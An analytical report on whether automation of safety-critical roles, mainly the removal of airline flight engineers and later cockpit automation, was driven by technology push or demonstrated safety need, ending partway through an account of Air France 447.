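# Technology Push and Demonstrated Need in Decisions to Automate Safety-Critical Roles

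## What do technology push and demonstrated need mean?

A safety-critical role is a job in which a mistake or an absence can directly cause death, injury or comparable large-scale harm. Airline pilots, ships' officers and railway signallers hold such roles, and for decades their employers have handed parts of the work to machines. Often the person keeps working alongside the machine, but in other cases the employer removes the person, as airlines did with the flight engineer, once the third member of many cockpit crews.

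An employer who replaces a person with a machine in this way may do so for safety or for another reason. According to one common account, employers adopted the machines because they were available or cheap, and the argument that they were safe came afterwards. That could be true of cockpits but not of ships. Two terms help to test it. *Technology push* is adoption that starts from what a technology can do or save, before anyone has shown a problem that it solves. A *demonstrated need* is a measured shortfall, here in safety, that exists before anyone chooses the technology and that the technology demonstrably reduces.

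### Push and pull in the economics of innovation

The vocabulary comes from economists, who used it for the somewhat different question of why inventions appear when and where they do. The technology-push view is that science and engineering advance, and new products follow from what those advances make possible. The demand-pull view is that people want something enough to pay for it, and the prospect of profit draws inventors to the problem.

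The economist Jacob Schmookler made the best-known early case for demand. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, Schmookler (1962) granted that every invention builds on earlier knowledge, but thought this didn't explain why inventions appear some time after the knowledge they use, or why only some of the inventions that a body of knowledge permits ever appear. He looked for the answer mainly in expected costs and benefits, and tested it most fully on American railways, comparing patents for railway equipment with railway investment and share prices over roughly a century. The three series rose and fell together. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912.

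If waves of invention had set off the waves of investment, as a pure push account holds, patents should have turned first, but they generally turned one to three years after investment. After allowing for the time the Patent Office took to grant a patent, Schmookler concluded that the two had moved more or less in step. Scientific discoveries also played no obvious part in triggering the important inventions in the study's four industries, though some inventions in petroleum refining and papermaking could not have happened without advances in chemistry.

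Many similar studies followed, and by the late 1970s some writers treated the primacy of demand as settled. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed a number of these studies and judged their findings "seriously flawed and, in many cases, invalid". They objected mainly that most of the studies defined "demand" so loosely that it included influences which belonged under other headings and bore little resemblance to what economists ordinarily mean by market demand. The studies also asked different questions about different kinds of innovation, so their results did not add up to one finding. A reader's summary of the paper on AcaWiki lists further faults, including choosing cases by their outcome and focusing on how inventions spread when the question was where they came from. Mowery and Rosenberg held that demand and supply were both crucial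 and objected to the exclusive preoccupation with either.

Later evidence fits that verdict fairly well. Schmookler had also compared up to 23 industries and found that investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variation in the number of patents for equipment that each industry would use. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, repeated the comparison with patents from 443 American corporations, sorted by hand into 245 manufacturing industries. Investment accounted for about 54 per cent of the variation in equipment inventions, while the corresponding measures of demand accounted for only 15 to 20 per cent of the variation in inventions for industrial materials. Demand did influence invention, but a good deal less than the original sample had suggested. Differences in technological opportunity between industries also had a significant effect.

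A product must succeed both technically and commercially, which is the simplest reason why push and pull usually mix. Kline and Rosenberg's chapter *An Overview of Innovation* (1986) gives the example of Concorde, which was brilliantly engineered but failed commercially. The chapter puts its fuel costs per passenger mile at 15 or more times those of a Boeing 747. It also cites a tabulation of more than 1,000 successful innovations, of which almost three-quarters reportedly began with a perceived market need and the rest with a perceived technical opportunity. That count covers only successes, and it depends on how people described the origins of projects that had already succeeded. Chidamber and Kon's *A research retrospective of innovation inception and success* (1994) reviewed eight key studies and found the evidence on push against pull inconclusive. More recently, researchers have largely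 stopped asking which matters more. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) treats push and pull as interacting influences and cites a history of computing that links each to different phases of a technology's development.

These ideas need two adjustments before they can be applied to cockpits and ships' bridges. First, Schmookler wanted to explain invention, whereas the decision here is whether to adopt a machine. An employer can adopt one decades after its invention, for reasons the inventor never had in mind. Second, economists count an airline's wish for a smaller payroll as demand, so they would call buying a device that shrinks the payroll a case of demand pull. Under the definitions above, the same purchase counts as technology push if nobody had first shown a problem for the device to solve. The definition of need is deliberately narrower because Mowery and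 Rosenberg's complaint about "demand" also applies to "need". If anything an employer would like to have counts as a need, then every machine ever bought met a need, and the term no longer distinguishes between cases.

### Five motives for replacing a person

An employer's actual reasons tend to fall under five headings.

- *The technology exists.* Thomas Edison built a machine to tally votes in Congress almost instantly, and Kline and Rosenberg report that several congressmen told him it was the last thing they wanted.
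- *It costs less.* Shipping containers needed only simple changes to ships and docks, and they cut the labour cost of handling cargo very substantially.
- *Staff are short.* A shipping line that cannot fill its officers' posts orders a vessel that needs fewer officers.
- *It does what people cannot.* A salvage company sends a remotely operated vehicle to a depth that no diver could survive.
- *It reduces accidents.* A railway counts the collisions that follow missed red signals, then fits equipment that brakes the train.

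Only the railway starts from a measured shortfall in safety. The salvage company might also have a safety argument, depending on what it would have done without the vehicle. If it would have sent divers as deep as they could go, the vehicle spares them that risk. If it would have sent nobody, the vehicle makes new work possible but prevents no accidents.

Staff shortage is the motive most easily mistaken for a safety need. The shortage is often real, and it can be serious for people who depend on the service. But it shows that the employer cannot fill posts on the terms it offers. The employer could raise pay, train more people, run fewer services, or run the same services with fewer people on each. Vacancy figures don't show whether the last option is as safe as the present arrangement. A shortage can become a safety problem, for instance when the remaining staff work longer hours and make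 more mistakes. The employer would then have to measure the fatigue or the mistakes and show that the machine reduces them.

Real decisions combine several of these motives. An employer may believe that a machine will both save wages and prevent accidents, and the manufacturer will usually advertise both, so the claimed benefits are poor evidence of motive. Better evidence is which benefit anyone had measured before the purchase, and whether the employer would have bought the machine without that benefit.

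### Functions, roles and levels of automation

The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as the "independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a person used to perform that function. A function is narrower than a role. Holding an aircraft at a set altitude is a function. An engineer can specify it, measure how far the aircraft strays, and compare an autopilot with a pilot. Flying the aircraft is a role, which includes many such functions but also noticing what nobody specified in advance, deciding what to do about it, and being accountable for the result.

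A machine can therefore outperform a person at every function on the list and still leave part of the role undone. Suppose, as an invented example, that in every million voyages a crew's own mistakes cause two accidents, while equipment faults, weather and other traffic create ten dangerous situations, nine of which the crew keeps from becoming accidents. The total is three accidents, and investigators will attribute two of them to human error. If a machine that makes no mistakes of its own replaces the crew but prevents only five of the ten potential accidents, the total rises to five. If it prevents nine, the total falls to one. The result depends on how often the machine can match *human recovery*, in which a person prevents an accident by noticing and correcting a fault. Accident statistics rarely record these cases, so someone who reads only the accident reports would see that people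 caused two accidents in three and might expect replacing the crew to remove those two without adding any others.

Employers rarely lay out a whole role before deciding which parts to automate. In a 1997 paper on how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley warned against the more common approach, in which designers automate whatever is convenient and leave the operator with the remaining tasks. They called it "abuse" when designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for its effect on human performance.

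This report therefore distinguishes *assistance*, which adds a safeguard while the person stays, from *replacement*, which removes the person. The same device can do either. A collision alarm on a ship's bridge is assistance while an officer still keeps watch, but it becomes part of a replacement if the owner takes the officer away because the alarm is there. Evidence about one use does not automatically apply to the other. If accidents fall after owners fit the alarm, that is evidence about officers and alarms working together. Judging how the alarm performs without an officer takes separate evidence (how much is a statistical question for later).

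Many arrangements lie between the two extremes, and human-factors researchers have graded them into levels of automation. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), the practice began with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. At the bottom of the scale, the person does everything. In the middle, the computer acts if the person approves or, one level higher, unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the top, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea in 2000 by dividing the work into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A radar display that plots every nearby ship but leaves the steering to the officer is highly automated in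 the early stages and hardly at all in the last, a difference that a single automation rating for the ship would hide.

Similar scales now exist for AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps and act through tools or equipment without a person approving each step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades them by what remains for the user to do. The levels range from an operator, who directs the work, to an observer, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. One level below the observer is the approver, whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. The framework lists as an open problem how to keep approvers from losing attention and giving meaningless approvals. An employer could keep a person in either position and describe the system as assistance. But if that person can no longer notice a fault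 in time to correct it, the employer has replaced the human recovery part of the role.

### Three questions for each case

The cases that follow range from airliners to trading floors. For each one, we ask why the organisation adopted the machine, what anyone knew about its safety at the time, and what people learned later.

The motive for a decision, the evidence available at the time and the later safety record can point in different directions, so they should be assessed separately. The best evidence of motive is what employers, manufacturers, unions and regulators wrote while the decision was still open, because all of them have an incentive to give a more flattering account once the results are known. The evidence available at the time might be an accident count, a trial or very little. Later results may support a decision made on little evidence or count against one based on careful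 work. If an airline cut a post to save wages and afterwards had fewer accidents, its safety record did improve, but the airline was not responding to a safety need.

A commercial motive does not show that a change is unsafe. Cheap machines can be safer than the people they replace, and a device bought purely to prevent accidents can fail to prevent any. But motive does affect how closely to check a safety claim. An employer who would save a salary on every trip has a reason to interpret ambiguous safety data in the machine's favor, and a union that would lose the post has a reason to interpret the same data against it, so both sides' claims should be checked against the data.

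## How was the flight engineer removed from airliners?

Starting in the mid-1960s, airlines stopped carrying flight engineers, mostly by buying jets designed for two pilots. The pilots' union fought the change, and in 1981 President Reagan asked three experts to review the safety evidence. Their report makes this case unusually well documented.

### What the third crew member did

The first flight engineers were mechanics. FAA historian Nick Komons recounts in the agency's *World* (1981) that Pan American began carrying one in 1933 because its Latin American routes had few repair facilities. In 1940 TWA put an engineer on the four-engined Boeing 307 to take over manual tasks from the pilots. The number of items that needed the pilots' attention grew from 188 in the DC-3 to 445 in the DC-6. Lockheed's Constellation had 629, but Lockheed gave 395 of them to an engineer with his own panel.

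In 1948, after a run of fatal crashes, the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the US safety regulator, required a flight engineer on every four-engined airliner with a maximum take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. Komons calls the rule arbitrary. Weight did not determine workload, none of the crashes had resulted from the lack of an engineer, and the rule left out the 73,000-pound DC-4, the type involved in most of them. American Airlines protested that an engineer would have nothing to do on a DC-6, which had no station for him. The Board replied that he could still be useful as an extra pair of eyes. So the Board had not shown a need for the post either, at least on aircraft that did not already have an engineer.

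A decade later, two unions disagreed about who should sit in the third seat. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted a pilot there, and the Flight Engineers' International Association wanted to keep its mechanics. Some airlines carried four people to avoid a strike, although the fourth had no meaningful duties. A presidential commission eventually backed removing the engineer because, according to Time's *Aviation*, the jets already carried three pilots and their simpler engines did not need an engineer's full-time attention. At airlines such as Delta, the third seat had long been a pilot's first step towards becoming a captain, so abolishing it would eliminate pilots' jobs.

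### The money and the jobs

In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight rule and began judging each new design by the crew's workload. It certified the DC-9 and the British BAC-111 for two people that year, and the Boeing 737 in 1967. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces how ALPA contested the 737 airline by airline. Federal arbitrators gave United's 737s a third crew member in 1970, and three other airlines followed. Pilots at one of these, Wien, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the post. After the strike ended in 1979, United and Western were the only US airlines still flying the 737 with a crew of three. By 1980 two-crew jets accounted for about 42 per cent of scheduled airline passenger departures.

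A contemporary report, the Christian Science Monitor's *Storm over crew sizes rattles troubled airline industry*, put the cost of a third crew member at 3 to 5 per cent of operating costs, and at $4 million a year for Western's 737s. Aloha's president called the third seat "featherbedding", and Aloha and other airlines said they would cancel orders for any new aircraft that required it. Manufacturers also had a reason to want two-person cockpits, because foreign competitors were offering aircraft that regulators abroad had approved for two-person crews. Boeing recalls wanting a two-person cockpit, at least as an option, to save airlines weight and operating costs in *767-300 Flight Deck*, a caption in its image archive. By the end of 1978 it was planning three cockpit layouts for the 767.

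Opponents of two-pilot crews had thousands of jobs at stake. Pilots had worried about losing jobs to automation since the first jets, and Komons quotes a former ALPA president on the fear that "the machine is somehow going to displace the people". When the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a longer and heavier DC-9, for two pilots in August 1980, ALPA challenged the decision in court and said its members would not fly the aircraft without a third pilot. A walkout was due on 2 March 1981. The union called it off after an agreement that led to the Task Force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981).

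McLucas and colleagues did not attribute either side's position to self-interest alone. They reasoned that an airline that cut a necessary crew member would have accidents and lose passengers, and that a union that forced needless costs on airlines could bankrupt its members' employers. They also noticed that pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two-person crews were as safe, while pilots used to two-person crews did not.

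### How the FAA decided that two were enough

Under the 1965 rule, a manufacturer must show that its proposed crew is sufficient for safe operation. The FAA considers each person's workload, how easily the crew can reach and use the controls, and the kinds of flying the aircraft will do. An appendix lists the tasks that count toward workload, such as navigation and collision avoidance, and the factors that increase it, such as the number and urgency of the procedures.

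Douglas had made it possible for two people to fly the DC-9 by putting all the flight controls within reach of either pilot and all the indicators within view, and by simplifying other systems. On the DC-9-80, it also replaced the separate autopilot, autothrottle, speed-command system and flight director (an instrument that shows the pilot how to steer) with a digital flight guidance system. Either of the new system's two computers could run all of it, and it could control the throttles throughout the flight instead of only on the approach. The FAA counted ten changes from the previous model, the DC-9-50, that reduced the pilots' workload, including nine that eliminated a task.

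Douglas relied on task and time-line analysis to measure workload. Engineers list the observable actions each phase of flight requires, compare the time needed with the time available, and check the result against an earlier aircraft's. Douglas conceded that this method misses mental workload. A pilot monitoring a computer may have a lot to keep track of while hardly moving his hands.

Douglas and the FAA therefore also ran a "mini-airline". Each team of their pilots flew airline-style routes for three consecutive days, by day and night and in busy airspace. The teams dealt with equipment failures and simulated emergencies, including an incapacitated pilot. Afterwards, the evaluators all agreed that two people could operate the aircraft safely.

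ALPA objected that these were test pilots, not ordinary airline pilots, and that averaging the workload hid its peaks. It also pointed out that the daily logs recorded many pilot errors even though the workload had never been high. It wanted two-person and three-person crews to fly the same realistic scenarios in a simulator. McLucas and colleagues agreed that the FAA's methods had shortcomings but found no validated methods that were better. They rejected the simulator comparison because training, procedures and personalities also affect performance, and they doubted that any practical experiment could isolate the effect of crew size. The FAA believed that the law allowed it only to accept or reject the crew a manufacturer proposed, not to make the manufacturer evaluate a different one.

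The certification tests were evidence that two people could do the job, but they could not show whether three would do it more safely. The DC-9-80 was compared with another two-crew aircraft, and Boeing planned to compare the 757 and 767 with the 737, also a two-crew aircraft. Anyone who wanted to compare two-person and three-person crews had to use records of actual flights.

### The accident record

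The Task Force had 120 days. Its chairman was John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and its members included Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the Air Force. They held ten days of public hearings, rode in cockpits and borrowed specialists, mainly from NASA and the Air Force. They also checked the accident studies each side cited and found problems in all the main ones.

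Boeing had compared accident rates worldwide and claimed that two-crew jets were significantly safer. McLucas and colleagues had no serious objection to the data but did not accept the conclusion. In most of the accidents, they saw no link to crew size. Often only the pilot at the controls had time to act, or the captain already had all the information he could reasonably have had.

ALPA replied to Boeing that the two groups were not comparable because the three-crew group included wide-body aircraft, which had higher accident rates. The Task Force thought this objection might have some merit. But ALPA then added several propeller-driven types to the two-crew group. These had a significantly higher rate of crew-related accidents than the two-crew jets, so the groups in ALPA's own comparison were not comparable either.

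An FAA study had also found a significantly lower accident rate with two crew members than with three. The FAA had tried to exclude accidents that could not have involved the crew, but had applied its criteria inconsistently. When the Task Force reapplied them, it excluded 50 more accidents, and the two-crew rate became slightly, but not significantly, higher than the three-crew rate.

The Task Force then assembled its own data on 230 accidents to scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. It classified 74 of them as crew-related, meaning that federal investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a probable cause or a factor.

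| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-member crews | Three-member crews |
|---|---:|---:|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The widest gap, 2.86 against 6.28, was the only statistically significant one. It is weak evidence about crews, because most of it came from the Boeing 747, whose accidents were mainly turbulence injuries. Investigators count a flight as an accident if anyone aboard is seriously hurt, even if the aircraft is undamaged.

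Whether two-person or three-person crews had the lower rate of crew-related accidents depends on the measure of exposure. Two-person crews had a slightly lower rate per departure, but their rate per flight hour was about 65 per cent higher. The rates imply that the average two-crew flight lasted about 55 minutes and the average three-crew flight nearly twice as long, so two-crew jets took off and landed much more often per flight hour. The Task Force considered departures the more meaningful measure because most accidents happen near airports. That is reasonable, but the choice also favors two-person crews.

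The two groups differed in much more than crew size. The two-crew aircraft were all small twin-engined jets, while the three-crew group ranged from the 737 to the 747. Only the 737 flew with both sizes of crew, and the Task Force found no significant difference there either. The Task Force also read the investigators' files on the 74 crew-related accidents, but the investigators had not considered crew size in any of them, even indirectly.

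### What a third person might have prevented

ALPA's case rested largely on human recovery. The best evidence of it came from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and controllers voluntarily report hazards, including their own mistakes. McLucas and colleagues analysed its reports from May 1978 to June 1980, and the results favoured a crew of three. Crews of two reported straying from their assigned altitude at a significantly higher rate, as well as more trouble with distractions. The Task Force also found that when three-member crews reported a near-collision in which they had seen the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third crew member had spotted it first in 37 per cent of cases.

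If three people looked out equally well, each would see the other aircraft first about a third of the time, so the third person, at 37 per cent, was doing his share despite a more restricted view. He did not necessarily prevent a collision in each of those cases, because one of the pilots might have seen the other aircraft a few seconds later.

The Task Force set these reports aside because nobody verified them, pilots chose whether to submit them, and the database did not record crew size. Analysts had to infer crew size from clues in each narrative, such as the route. They managed this for 86 of the 149 altitude reports from twin-engined aircraft and divided the other 63 in proportion to departures. The large ongoing dispute over crew size could also have affected what pilots chose to report. A separate FAA collection of near-collision reports, also voluntary, showed the opposite pattern,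 with 25.17 reports per million departures for crews of three and 15.09 for crews of two.

These are good reasons not to base a decision on the reports. But setting them aside left mainly data on accidents and rule violations, which omit successful recoveries. The Task Force overlooked this problem at least once. To rebut ALPA's claim that the third crew member was a valuable monitor, it cited a federal study of 17 approach and landing accidents. Twelve of these involved crews of three, and the third crew member had warned the pilot of a deviation only twice. But the study covered only accidents, so it excluded any approach where such a warning had prevented one.

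ALPA also argued that a third crew member was a safeguard if a pilot fell ill. The evidence favored the Task Force, which found 84 cases of a crew member becoming incapacitated in flight on US airlines, and no fatal accident linked to any known case on scheduled services. In both two- and three-person crews, the remaining pilot had taken over successfully, even at critical stages of an approach.

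### From "indistinguishable" to "at least as safe"

The Task Force judged that crews of two and three had "statistically indistinguishable safety records". It concluded from this that aircraft flown by two were "at least as safe" as aircraft flown by three.

The statistics alone do not show that two-person crews were at least as safe as three-person crews. A comparison can fail to find a significant difference because none exists or because there were too few accidents to detect one. The published rates imply that only about 23 of the 74 crew-related accidents involved two-person crews, and a later section calculates the resulting uncertainty. If "indistinguishable" meant "at least as safe", the same data would also have shown that three-person crews were at least as safe as two-person crews, and ALPA could have used that result to argue for keeping the flight engineer.

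The Task Force's better argument was the amount of experience behind the comparison. Two-person crews had flown jets for more than 14 years, with over 19 million departures and 17 million flight hours. If removing the third person had made flying several times as dangerous, the increase would almost certainly have appeared in that record, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed. All that experience also came from small jets on short flights, whereas the 767 was a wide-body. The Task Force saw nothing in an aircraft's size that required a larger crew, but it said only that two people could "potentially" operate the 757 and 767 safely, and it left the final decision to certification.

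ALPA's leaders agreed to abide by the verdict, and the union has since described the evidence as stronger than it was. Freeze (2022) writes in *Aviation's Safeguard*, an article in the union's magazine, that ALPA accepted two-pilot crews only after rigorous tests had proved them safe. Freeze also writes that Boeing required a crew of three on the first 737s, although the FAA had certified the aircraft for two.

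### The Boeing 767 and the motive

About 30 Boeing 767s were already in production with three-crew cockpits when the Task Force reported, according to AIN's *777X Changes Force Boeing to Learn Lessons From Past Mistakes* (2026). Boeing set up a special line to convert them. Workers took out the engineer's panel, with its hundreds of gauges, switches and lights, rearranged the overhead panel and installed electronic displays to replace the engineer's monitoring. Each aircraft had reached a different stage of assembly, so each needed its own plan.

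The July 1981 decision was a finding by the Task Force, although AIN describes it as permission from the FAA. The FAA still had to certify the aircraft. At the time, Boeing planned to certify a three-crew 767 in July 1982 and a two-crew version in February 1983. The two-person cockpit soon became the standard, though not everywhere. Australian Aviation's *Two Versus Three* reported that the Australian airline Ansett ordered its 767s with three cockpit seats.

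Judged by motive, removing the flight engineer was largely a case of technology push. Airlines and manufacturers wanted to save money, and new electronics let them do without a flight engineer on larger aircraft. Nobody had first measured a safety problem that flight engineers were causing. Boeing argued that crews of two were safer, and suggested that people with too little to do might become complacent. But it first presented its accident study in March 1980, more than a year after it began planning two-person cockpits for the 767.

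By the time Boeing designed the 767, two-crew jets had been in service for over a decade, and the FAA had published a comparison of their accident record with that of three-crew jets in December 1978. The Task Force completed its review before any airline received a 767. Its conclusion was stronger than its evidence, but the evidence was substantial, and the airlines' opponents had a real chance to challenge it before the third seat was removed from the new aircraft. The common account, in which the safety argument comes only afterwards, therefore fits less well.

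## Did cockpit automation make flying safer?

Nearly every airliner designed since about 1980 has a two-pilot cockpit and far more automation than earlier jets, and these aircraft have much lower accident rates. Safety was only one of several reasons for the automation. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), written by human-factors specialists and test pilots, lists the usual aims as reducing the crew's workload, adding capability and saving fuel, and notes that safety "also stood to benefit". According to FlightGlobal, manufacturers also badly wanted wide-body jets to fly without a flight engineer.

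### Warnings from the early 1980s

While the dispute over crew size continued, Wiener and Curry (1980), two researchers working at NASA, examined how automation affected pilots. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, they argued that microprocessors had made it possible to automate most cockpit functions, so designers now had to ask whether they should. They thought autopilots and warning systems had improved safety. But they doubted that automating a function always made the whole system safer, and suspected that cockpits might already have passed the best level of automation. They also noted strong commercial pressure. One analysis suggested that a 3 per cent saving in fuel could raise profits at a major US airline by 23 per cent.

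Three years later, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is still the standard reference. The paper is mainly about process plants, where operators monitor automatic controls, but most of the ironies it describes have a cockpit counterpart among the accidents Wiener and Curry described.

A designer who wants to remove an unreliable operator can make mistakes too. The Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner, had a device that sensed when an engine lost power on take-off and turned its propeller blades edge-on to the wind to cut drag. It was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine. On a flight out of Los Angeles, a broken hose triggered the device on a healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also working, and people died when the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

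Designers also leave people the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. When a US Airways A320 hit a flock of birds over New York in 2009 and lost thrust in both engines, the captain had to decide within minutes whether he could reach an airport. He decided he could not and landed on the Hudson River, and everyone survived.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without practice. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator usually takes over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than average from someone who is out of practice. One airline's training manager told Wiener and Curry that good copilots became passive after eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. The airline doubled their en-route training time when they moved to the older Boeing 707 to become captains.

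The person taking over also needs to know what the machine has been doing. An operator in manual control learns this as he works, but someone who has only been watching has to work it out in a hurry. Wiener and Curry describe a Pan American 707 whose autopilot disengaged at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic without the crew noticing. The aircraft entered a steep spiral before they acted and lost 30,000 feet before they recovered. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

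People are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated observers could not sustain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami relied on the autopilot to fly while they tried to fix a landing-gear light. They did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude, and they flew into the Everglades. The light had distracted them, so fading attention alone does not explain the accident.

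Engineers install a machine because it outperforms the operator, yet they then ask the operator to check it. The crew of a Texas International DC-9 faced this problem at Denver when a stall warning went off just as they were lifting the nose for take-off. Their speed looked normal, and both pilots had had false stall warnings before, but they had a split second to decide and they believed the warning. It was false, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

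Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Wiener and Curry picked their examples to illustrate hazards, so the examples don't show how common such accidents were. At the time, they knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on a loss of flying skill.

### Accident rates by aircraft generation

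The accident record since then has been much better than these warnings might suggest. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations by cockpit technology and gives each a ten-year average.

| Generation | First in service | Main change in the cockpit | Fatal accidents per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
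| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and flight management computers | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight envelope protection | 0.04 | 2025 |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's inputs. Envelope protection is software that stops the pilot from, for example, raising the nose so far that the wings stall.

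The figures for the first two generations come from earlier periods, when flying was more dangerous in many other ways. Only generations 3 and 4 can be compared over the same years, and generation 4's accident rate is less than a third of generation 3's. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of generation 4 flights in 2025. The comparison leaves out the Air India Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025, killing 260 people, because investigators have not yet classified the cause. Including that crash would not change the order of the generations.

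Part of the gap probably reflects the age of the aircraft and how they are used. Airbus counted three fatal accidents in 2025, all involving generation 3 aircraft. A regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington, a 32-year-old cargo 747 veered off a runway and hit a ground vehicle, and a 34-year-old cargo MD-11 lost an engine from its wing on take-off. Fly-by-wire seems unlikely to have prevented the helicopter collision or the engine loss.

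The difference is much smaller between two similar aircraft. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists accidents in which the aircraft was a total loss and at least one person died, aboard or outside it. The original A320 family, from generation 4, has had 0.07 of these per million departures over its whole time in service. The 737-600 to -900, which do much the same work but belong to generation 3, have had 0.08. The A320 entered service about ten years earlier, so its rate includes some years when flying was more dangerous, and fly-by-wire may have reduced accidents by more than the difference between these rates. Still, an airliner can evidently be very safe without it.

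The best evidence for the technology is the fall in the kinds of accident it should help to prevent, which is more convincing than a fall in accidents overall. Envelope protection should prevent crashes in which pilots lose control in flight, and Airbus finds that the rate of fatal accidents of this kind is 91 per cent lower for generation 4 aircraft than for generation 3. Between generations 2 and 3, the rate of fatal crashes in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87 per cent. Navigation displays help to prevent these crashes, as do terrain warnings, which are a form of assistance. Better training could also have contributed to both falls.

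### Other causes of the improvement

Pilot training also changed a great deal over the same period, as airlines in the 1980s widely adopted crew resource management, which teaches pilots to share tasks, speak up and question each other's decisions. Engines became more reliable, and air traffic controllers got better radar and procedures. Airlines also began collecting far more data from routine flights and far more reports of minor incidents, which let them find hazards before an accident. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture, as well as its technology, for safer flying.

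In the United States, a joint government and industry team set out in 1998 to cut the airline fatality rate by 80 per cent within ten years through many different measures, and reported a fall of 83 per cent by 2007. Worldwide, Boeing finds that the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60 per cent between 2006–2015 and 2016–2025. Almost all airliners had two-pilot crews throughout both decades, so the removal of flight engineers cannot explain that fall.

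The 1996 FAA team explained that the effect of a single change is hard to measure from the accident rate. Accidents are so rare that a change such as longer training courses barely affects the rate, and several changes usually happen at once. The team also objected to an argument it had heard many times, that a design feature must be safe because it had not yet caused an accident.

### Mode confusion and loss of manual skill

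An autopilot has many modes, such as holding an altitude, descending at a set rate or climbing away from an abandoned landing. *Mode confusion* occurs when a pilot thinks the system is in one mode but it is in another, so an action that would be right in the first has an unexpected effect.

The accident that led to the FAA's study shows how this can kill. In April 1994, the copilot of a China Airlines A300-600 was landing at Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally selected the go-around mode, which is for climbing away. The crew then engaged the autopilot. The copilot kept pushing the nose down to reach the runway, while the autopilot counteracted him by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to raise the nose. The autopilot's corrections were slow and easy to miss. When the captain took over and gave up the landing, the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed,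 killing 264 people.

The FAA's team found concerns about pilots' awareness of automation modes in every aircraft type it studied. Crews kept asking "What is it doing now?" and "What will it do next?" The team attributed the problem to weaknesses in design, training and regulation as well as to pilots. For instance, regulators assessed new cockpits mainly by crew workload, with little attention to the errors the design might cause.

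A second review, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), came out 17 years later. The group, which had co-chairs from the FAA, the pilots' union and the airlines' trade association, studied 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 reports from pilots and controllers, and data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights. It concluded that automated systems had contributed significantly to safety, but that mode confusion still occurred and that pilots sometimes relied on the automation too much or hesitated to intervene.

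Investigators had identified manual handling errors as a factor in more than 60 per cent of the 26 accidents. The group had chosen cases that involved managing the flight path, so this figure does not apply to all airline accidents. It also does not show that automation had eroded the pilots' skills, since pilots made handling errors long before they had computers.

Evidence of such erosion was thin. Nearly every organisation the group interviewed mentioned a possible decline, but few could document it, because airlines do not usually measure manual skill. Veillette and colleagues had found in 1995 that pilots of more automated aircraft handled the controls differently from pilots of less automated ones, especially in abnormal situations. The observed flights also suggest that crews struggle with manoeuvres they seldom perform. Crews went around on only 3 per cent of unstable approaches,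 and in 98 per cent of those go-arounds they exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. There are no comparable figures from before automation, so crews may never have been much better at go-arounds.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders and published its final report in 2012.

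The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes used to measure airspeed. The readings became unreliable, so the autopilot and then the automatic throttle disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without stall protection. The copilots had to fly by hand at an altitude where airline pilots rarely did so.

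The correct response was to hold a suitable pitch and engine power until the readings returned, which they did within about a minute. Instead, the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it, and the aircraft stalled.

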